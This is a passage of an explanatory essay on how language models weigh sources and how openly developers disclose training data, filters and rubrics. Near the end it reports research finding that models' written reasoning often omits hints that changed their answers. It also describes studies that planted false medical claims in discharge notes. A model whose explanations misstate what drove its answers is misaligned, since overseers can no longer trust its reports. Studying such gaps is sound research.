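An earlier, exploratory set of conversations did include ratings of arguments without a source. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rating of 0.65 to an unattributed argument for keeping Germany's debt limit, but 0.60 when the argument was attributed to a leader of the Social Democrats, because it seemed inconsistent with her party's position. In another, it gave 0.65 to an unattributed argument for reforming the limit, but 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his support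 was surprising. Either response could be reasonable, but the model gave no rule for when surprise should count for or against a source. The model also gave the ratings in each conversation one after another, so earlier ones may have influenced later ones.

### False claims in official-looking documents

In medicine, a model that defers to the wrong document can injure someone. In February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* of how models handle false medical claims. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where several of them work, they used real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted into each, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* adds that they presented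 each claim to the models once in neutral wording and ten times with a logical fallacy.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that 20 models accepted mistakes in discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media conversations, though the press release says there were nine models. One note falsely advised drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus, and several models accepted it. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, though *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* mentions exceptions.

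This fits the ranking of institutions over individuals, but the two kinds of text differed in more than their source. The Reddit claims were common myths that doctors and journalists have often corrected online, so the models had probably seen the corrections in training. The false recommendations in the notes were new and appeared among accurate details about a real patient. Putting the same claim in both kinds of text would better isolate the effect of the source.

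A small pilot study, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), did keep the claim the same while varying its source. AI agents first committed to a finding about a medical image, then received a false claim that contradicted it, either as output from a software tool or as prose attributed to a person. The table shows how often they accepted the false claim.

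| Model | False claim from a tool | False claim in attributed prose |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Second weakest | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Second strongest | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Strongest | 7.7% | 76.9% |

Stronger models were much better at rejecting a faulty tool but hardly better at rejecting a person's false claim. The percentages and significance tests imply only 13 to 18 cases per model, and the difference between tool and person was statistically significant only for the two strongest models. The form of the message changed along with its source, so the agents may have discounted anything that looked like tool output. They may also have taken the prose message for the user's opinion. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are different behaviours, and this pilot can't separate them.

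Format also matters for systems that search the web and write long reports. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave six such set-ups misleading sources and measured how often they adopted the false conclusion. They did so for 61.0% of high-authority sources, 57.7% of medium-authority ones and 46.2% of low-authority ones. The gap between formats was wider, from 61.0% for text presented as a research paper to 37.5% for a social media post, with blogs and news articles in between. Format is also easier to fake than authority, because anyone can lay out a false claim like a research paper.

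People also respond to a trusted name. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users messages with true or false news. Users found messages attributed to BBC News more credible than messages with no source. People may be more easily swayed than models on some tasks, since *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than models'.

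### How models rate news outlets

In most of these experiments, researchers chose sources whose standing was obvious. A model that searches the web also has to judge unfamiliar outlets. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models text from the homepages of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites on criteria such as accuracy, transparency and correction policies.

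The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it called unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rejected 33% of them. All three models rejected reliable right-leaning sites substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

To explain their ratings, the models gave keywords such as "neutral tone" for reliable sites and "sensationalism" for unreliable ones. A homepage can't show whether a news site corrects its mistakes, so the models had to judge largely by how the site sounded. The published version of the study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), compares six models with experts and other people. It concludes that models often match expert ratings but may do so by associating words rather than applying criteria.

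A site's name can also mislead a model. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a Llama model that rated the credibility of witneygazette.com as only medium because the address suggested a local news site. The researchers say this assumption was wrong, and a rating service had rated the site's credibility as high.

A second chatbot's agreement about a news outlet's credibility is much weaker evidence than a second independent expert's. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2025) compared how eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked news outlets. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with one another but only 0.59 with experts' rankings. Yang and Menczer also found a liberal bias in all eight models under default settings, though part of the measured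 bias could come from the experts' own views.

### Whom models expect to accept a biased claim

DeepSeek's reasoning about Taiwan used an author's nationality to infer what the author ought to believe. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make the reverse inference, from a biased claim to the kind of person who would accept it.

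Mothilal and colleagues describe social bias as a misplaced entitlement. They borrow the idea of an entitlement, which is a right to accept something without first having evidence for it. "People are generally trustworthy" is an example, because anyone who tried to prove it would have to start by trusting what people appear to do. "Only people from group A are generally trustworthy" is not an entitlement, because ordinary experience of other people can refute it, but it can feel just as basic to someone who holds it.

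They gave models 2,457 hateful or stereotyping texts and asked to whom each would be acceptable. The rules counted a text as acceptable to a person who, for example, knew it was true or was entitled to believe it. The model had to describe that person with a fixed list of traits, such as gender, or answer "Unknown". A second version of the task asked who would find the text unacceptable. No prompt contained any information about such a person, so "Unknown" was the right answer. The score was

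bias = α · μ,

where α is the share of texts for which a model named any traits and μ is the average number it then named. A model that named two traits for 30% of the texts would score 0.6 out of a possible 10.

The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named traits more often for texts against some groups than for texts against others. They often contrasted the targeted group with a dominant one, for example by naming men as the people who would accept an insult to women. Sometimes they said the targeted group would accept the insult, or that the dominant group would be the main people to reject it.

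One could object that some of these guesses are probably right, if more men than women believe that women are too emotional to lead. The team replies that a pattern in a group doesn't justify a conclusion about one person, and the instructions did allow "Unknown". But the task also told models to identify a person, which encourages guessing, so the scores may overstate how often models make such guesses unprompted. The objection is weaker for the cases where a model named the insulted group as accepting the insult. A model that makes that inference could discount a woman's complaint about sexism because she is a woman, which comes close to Fricker's testimonial injustice.

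### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Web search lets a model use sources that appeared after its training, including some written by other models. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by AI and launched by Elon Musk's company xAI. Geo News' *New ChatGPT model, GPT-5.2, caught fetching content from Musk's Grokipedia* reports that the *Guardian* asked ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 just over a dozen questions and that the model cited Grokipedia nine times. The topics included Iranian politics and the history of Holocaust denial.

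ChatGPT cited Grokipedia mostly on obscure questions, and didn't cite it when asked about well-known falsehoods, such as those about HIV. In one answer, it repeated a claim about links between an Iranian telecoms company and the supreme leader's office that went further than the established facts. OpenAI replied that its models draw on many sources and apply safety filters. Anthropic's Claude has cited Grokipedia too.

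A dozen questions chosen by journalists can't show how often this happens, and a citation doesn't prove that the cited page was wrong. The pattern is still worrying, because a search on an obscure topic returns few other pages to compare and the user is less likely to notice a mistake. An encyclopedia written by a model may also repeat errors that the chatbot learned from the same web text, in which case its agreement with the chatbot is no more independent than a second copy of Schuster's table.

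A citation at least lets the user see where a claim came from, but models don't always name their source. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to summarise the context of quotations. The models often left out the author's name, even when it was in the prompt. They omitted white authors, especially white men, less often than equally famous authors from other groups. The instructions limited the answer to one sentence, which probably explains some of the omissions but not the difference between groups.

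### When deferring to institutions is reasonable

The models' ranking of sources in Schuster's experiment was defensible. If two claims about a marriage are equally plausible and nothing else is known, a civil registry is a better guide than a stranger on social media, because it officially records marriages. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they don't think any fixed ranking suits every context.

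Whether an institution deserves this trust depends on whether it is in a position to know the truth and would report it even if it were unwelcome. A state-run newspaper may be reliable about train times but not about how many people died at a protest. If it would print "no deaths" whatever happened, its report is not evidence. In a 1951 study by Hovland and Weiss, American readers trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would choose *Pravda*. Schuster's experiment doesn't show that models would do this, because it used only invented newspapers with no track record.

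Honest institutions also make mistakes. A hospital discharge note is usually right, so a model should normally accept its details about the patient. But if the note includes advice to drink cold milk for internal bleeding, that advice conflicts with standard medical care, which has far more evidence behind it than one line in a note. Preferring the more official document wouldn't help, because that is where the error is. The model should point out the conflict and tell the patient to check with the hospital.

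A person is sometimes a more reliable source than an institution's records. Suppose a hospital record lists no allergies, but the patient says that penicillin once made her throat swell. She experienced the reaction herself, and the record may be blank because nobody asked her. If she is mistaken, believing her would usually just mean using a different antibiotic, but giving her penicillin could kill her if she is right. A model that helps to prescribe should therefore act on what she says until a doctor can test for the allergy.

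## What users and developers can see of these assumptions

How much anyone can find out about the assumptions behind a model's answer depends mostly on who built the model. If a chatbot gives a farmer's neighbour bad advice about cows and wet clover, the neighbour can't find out whether a filter dropped the farmer's post from the training data, a rater preferred a worse answer or an answer key was wrong. The neighbour has no equivalent of the hospital record that a patient can ask to see and have corrected.

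### What is public about each decision

Olmo 3 is an unusually open model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released it in November 2025 and published its weights, training text and training code. The table compares it with closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, whose weights and training text are private.

| Decision | Olmo 3 | A typical closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | The code and the text that passed | General statements that filtering took place |
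| Data mix | The text itself and the share from each kind of source | Broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed data |
| Rater instructions | The pairs of answers and how Ai2 chose the better one | Little for current models |
| Reward rubrics | The code for automatic checks and model judges | Mostly private |
| Reference answers | Published for the training questions | Public for many benchmarks, private for training questions |
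| Written rules | Mostly implicit in the training examples | A model specification or constitution, and some system prompts |

The closed developers disclose more of their written rules. Anthropic publishes how it wants Claude to treat a contested question, but not the examples it used to train Claude to do so. Olmo 3's training examples are public, and a researcher has to infer the norm from them, for instance by counting how often the preferred answers contain a hedge, which few users would do.

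Even Olmo 3 is only partly open. For many of its preference pairs, Ai2 had a large Qwen model from Alibaba write the preferred answer and a much smaller Qwen model write the rejected one. It's easy to see the norm, which is that the bigger model's answer counts as better. But Alibaba hasn't published the text that taught the bigger model what a good answer looks like, so outsiders can't trace the preference back to its source.

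### How open the large developers are

The broadest measure of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from several American universities have published since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. One indicator, for example, is whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

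The table shows the share of points earned in the areas closest to these decisions. Anthropic's scores are for Claude 4 and OpenAI's are for o3. Each company has since replaced its model.

| Area | Average | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 100% | 25% | 8% |
| What the data contains | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| What the model can do and how the company tested it | 40% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
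| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Eight companies scored zero on describing what their data contains, a category that covers the data's size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine or recreate it. One of them, AI21 Labs, scored 92% on describing how it acquired its data. A company can therefore disclose where its text came from without saying how much of it is in Yoruba or about farming. No company disclosed how much its training text overlapped with the benchmarks it reported results on.

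Roughly half of the companies described the stages of post-training and what each was for, and seven listed the abilities they had deliberately trained. None of the index's 100 indicators is specifically about disclosing a reward rubric, so IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, doesn't show that outsiders can see which answers the company's training rewarded.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) treated the rise as a sign that companies could disclose more, and much of the increase came from information they published for the index. The fall looks worse than it was because the team replaced or changed 91 of the 100 indicators in 2025, making several stricter, and scored four companies for the first time. Those four earned only 14 to 32 points each, and without them the 2025 average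 would have been 49.

But stricter scoring doesn't explain everything, because some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before, such as the energy AI21 Labs used for training. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep their data sources secret because copyright lawsuits make it risky to name them, and keep quiet about computing because they regard their resources as a competitive advantage. These reasons can't explain why IBM disclosed nearly everything and Mistral almost nothing, so companies seem to have a choice about how much to disclose.

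### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 and also covers open models. For models released before that date, companies have until August 2027 to publish the summary, and they must state and justify any gaps they can't reasonably fill.

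The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

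Companies were slow to comply. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) reviewed five summaries, mostly from open projects. Four passed, and the Swiss model Apertus got top marks throughout, which weakens the complaint that the work is too hard for a large company. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries.

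The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin then tracked the summaries as they appeared. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the lab had assessed 39 by the day enforcement began and that 20 were still missing. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the summaries named a data source that was then the subject of a lawsuit over AI training. The lab has since found 80 summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports vague and incomplete information.

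In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor discussed compliance informally with the office.

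California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems that people in the state can use. Developers must post a general description of their training datasets, including their sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

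### Whether a summary would reveal a filter

A company could comply fully with both laws without disclosing a filter's criteria. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its form a "common minimal baseline". The form covers where the text came from, roughly how much there is and when the company stopped collecting it. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset compiled from the published summaries, consists largely of size ranges, cut-off dates and yes-or-no answers about types of source. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that companies can give less detail about licensed data. The form's section on processing covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content, but companies don't have to explain how they judged quality.

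The size ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. FineWeb-Edu, the educational dataset from the section on filters, has 1.3 trillion tokens, so it falls in the middle range. An equally large random sample of FineWeb would fall in the same range, so the range doesn't show that FineWeb-Edu favours school-like pages.

A summary could lead readers to the filter by naming a public dataset. Companies must name the large public datasets they used, so a company that trained on FineWeb-Edu would have to list it, and a reader could then look up the prompt behind its filter. A company that ran its own filter on its own crawl would have no such dataset to name. It would have to list many of the websites it crawled most heavily, but a farming forum could appear on that list even if the filter had dropped the post about clover.

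California's law comes slightly closer, requiring developers to disclose whether they cleaned or processed a dataset and why. A developer might comply by writing "We removed low-quality text" without saying what counted as low quality.

The EU also requires companies to keep more detailed technical documentation, which is not made public. It must cover how they cleaned and filtered their data, and they must give it to the AI Office on request. Some of this should arguably stay confidential, because anyone who knows exactly how a filter scores pages can write propaganda that passes it. But the public then has to rely on the regulator's word that someone has checked the filtering.

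### How borrowed tools hide their criteria

The people who build models may not agree on these criteria either. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who worked with data for language models. The interviewees treated data quality as a top priority but didn't agree on what it was or how to measure it. Some relied on their own intuition, and others wrote code to check whatever mattered to their project.

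Ten interviews at a single company can't represent the industry, and the methods have changed since then. Many teams now have a model rate pages according to a written prompt, which at least puts the criteria into words. But developers still aren't certain what they are selecting, as Turki and colleagues acknowledged about their multilingual filter.

A shared classifier removes the disagreement that Qian and colleagues found, because everyone who uses it adopts one team's answer. Suppose a company building an assistant for farmers downloads FineWeb-Edu because models trained on it do well on benchmarks. The prompt's preference for grade-school material is encoded in the classifier's weights and then in the dataset's scores, but the company's own documentation may describe the data only as "high-quality web text". The filter may therefore have excluded advice on bloat in cattle without anyone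 at the company deciding that it wasn't worth learning.

Testing may not reveal the gap either. If the company checks its assistant with MMLU, which has no questions on farming, the missing advice won't lower the score. The company could then see a good score and wrongly conclude that losing those pages did no harm.

The gaps are harder to trace to FineWeb-Edu if another company trains its model on the assistant's answers. That model could have the same gaps without using FineWeb-Edu, and its maker would have no reason to mention the dataset. Only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed which other models theirs depended on.

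Reusing tools still makes sense. A small team can't afford to have a large model rate hundreds of thousands of pages, and a hastily built filter might be worse. Shared tools also get more scrutiny. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz could show that FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours Wikipedia's style because Hugging Face had released it, and the dataset's users can now allow for this. Reuse becomes a problem when a team adopts the score without stating the criteria behind it, which a sentence in the documentation could prevent.

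### What users notice

Users see only the answers, and some treat them as final. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) covers a talk in which the Princeton computer scientist predicted that people may come to settle most simple factual questions by asking a chatbot. He compared this to the way Wikipedia gained people's trust, but called the change neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable. The article also repeats a figure from *Fortune* that 10% of Americans in a Pew survey already use chatbots this way. Because the figure comes through two news outlets, it is a rough guide at best.

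Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had more than 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to political questions. On average, participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted.

A person with strong views may see a fair answer as hostile, so perceived slant doesn't prove actual slant. The result does show that people look for bias on topics they already know are disputed. Someone reading an answer about clover, however, may not know that farmers and textbooks emphasize different things, and in that case she has no reason to wonder which of them the model learned from.

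Leo Lo, the dean of libraries at the University of Virginia, sorts chatbot answers into four types in *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot's answer* (2026), an essay carried by the Kansas Press Association. Some answers report facts that a reader can check, while others interpret evidence, create something new such as a eulogy, or advise on what to do. All four types come in much the same fluent and authoritative form, so the form doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

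Lo asked Google how much screen time is too much for a teenager. The AI-generated answer gave a limit of two hours, followed by a note that paediatric guidance puts more weight on the quality and context of screen use. The American Academy of Pediatrics gives no exact limit for teenagers, so the question called for interpretation even though it seemed to have a numerical answer. Lo also points out that a single reply can move from what a guideline recommends to what a particular person should do without any change of tone. His essay argues from a few searches, and he thought Google's answers were good, but the problem he describes can arise even when the answers are right.

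### Whether citations and hedges help

Links to sources could help users tell these cases apart, if they open the links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a more useful effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In an experiment with 308 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. The two studies measured different things. A person may trust an answer more on seeing a link and still catch a mistake by opening it, so citations probably help only as much as people use them.

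Stated uncertainty has a more consistent effect. People tended to look up answers that began with a hedge, as the section on rewards described. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people generally overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's own confidence, people's estimates of its accuracy came closer to its actual accuracy.

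Neither citations nor stated confidence shows users the norms behind an answer. A citation shows a page the model found, but not the pages a filter removed before training. Stated confidence doesn't show whose accounts the model learned from.

### Disclosure, audits and asking the model

Disclosure has helped most when it has given researchers something to test. Gururangan and colleagues could rebuild GPT-3's filter because OpenAI had described how it worked. Without that description, they could only have guessed why a model wrote more easily in some styles than in others. There is much less reason to expect disclosure to help ordinary users directly. Marchal and colleagues note that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, and this also applies to reading technical reports about filters.

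In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what companies should publish, for whom and to inform which decisions. Partnership on AI, which employs Wallace and uses Allison-Hope as a consultant, published the disclosure recommendations they discuss. Their question is still useful for assessing the EU's summaries. A list of websites helps a newspaper find out whether a company used its articles, but a researcher studying whose knowledge a model lacks would learn more from the filter itself and a random sample of the pages it rejected.

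Outside audits, such as FutureHouse's audit of Humanity's Last Exam and Gema and colleagues' check of MMLU, have found mistakes that the people in charge of the benchmarks had missed or left in place. Audits can also work without a company's cooperation. Waight and colleagues needed only commercial models' answers to find that the language of a question changed the models' answers about China. But they had to retrain an open model to show that state media can cause such a shift, because a pattern is harder to explain from answers alone.

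Auditors with inside access could do more. Five companies in the transparency index named the outside parties they hired to evaluate their models' risks. None of the index's indicators covers an outside audit of a quality filter or an answer key. A company could commission a thorough test of whether its model helps people build weapons without anyone checking whose writing it had filtered out. In Europe, the AI Office could examine the private documentation on filtering, but its first requests to companies, according to Mondaq, concerned safety, security, copyright and the missing summaries.

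The easiest way to look for these assumptions is to ask the model which sources it treats as reliable or what its training left out. Models can answer some questions of this kind accurately. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to make risky economic choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky. When asked about themselves, the models described their attitude as risk-seeking. A developer could use such questions to look for norms they hadn't meant to train.

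Models' explanations of their answers aren't reliable enough to replace other evidence. In Schuster's experiment on conflicting facts, models sometimes said that the kind of source they had just gone against was the more credible one. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar gap. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and selected cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but a user can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is accurate.

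Better self-knowledge wouldn't let a model identify the pages filtered out of its training data, because developers apply the filters before training. If a user asks whether the developer left out farmers' forums, the model can only repeat what other people have written about filters, unless the developer has given it that information.

A user can learn more by asking about the claim than by asking about the model. Lo suggests asking for the strongest evidence for a different conclusion. This can work because models often have more relevant information than their first answer includes, as Kirsten and colleagues found when they asked for further examples. Someone who has learned that clover is good feed for cattle could ask when it is dangerous. If the model's training data covered bloat, that question makes the model more likely to mention it.
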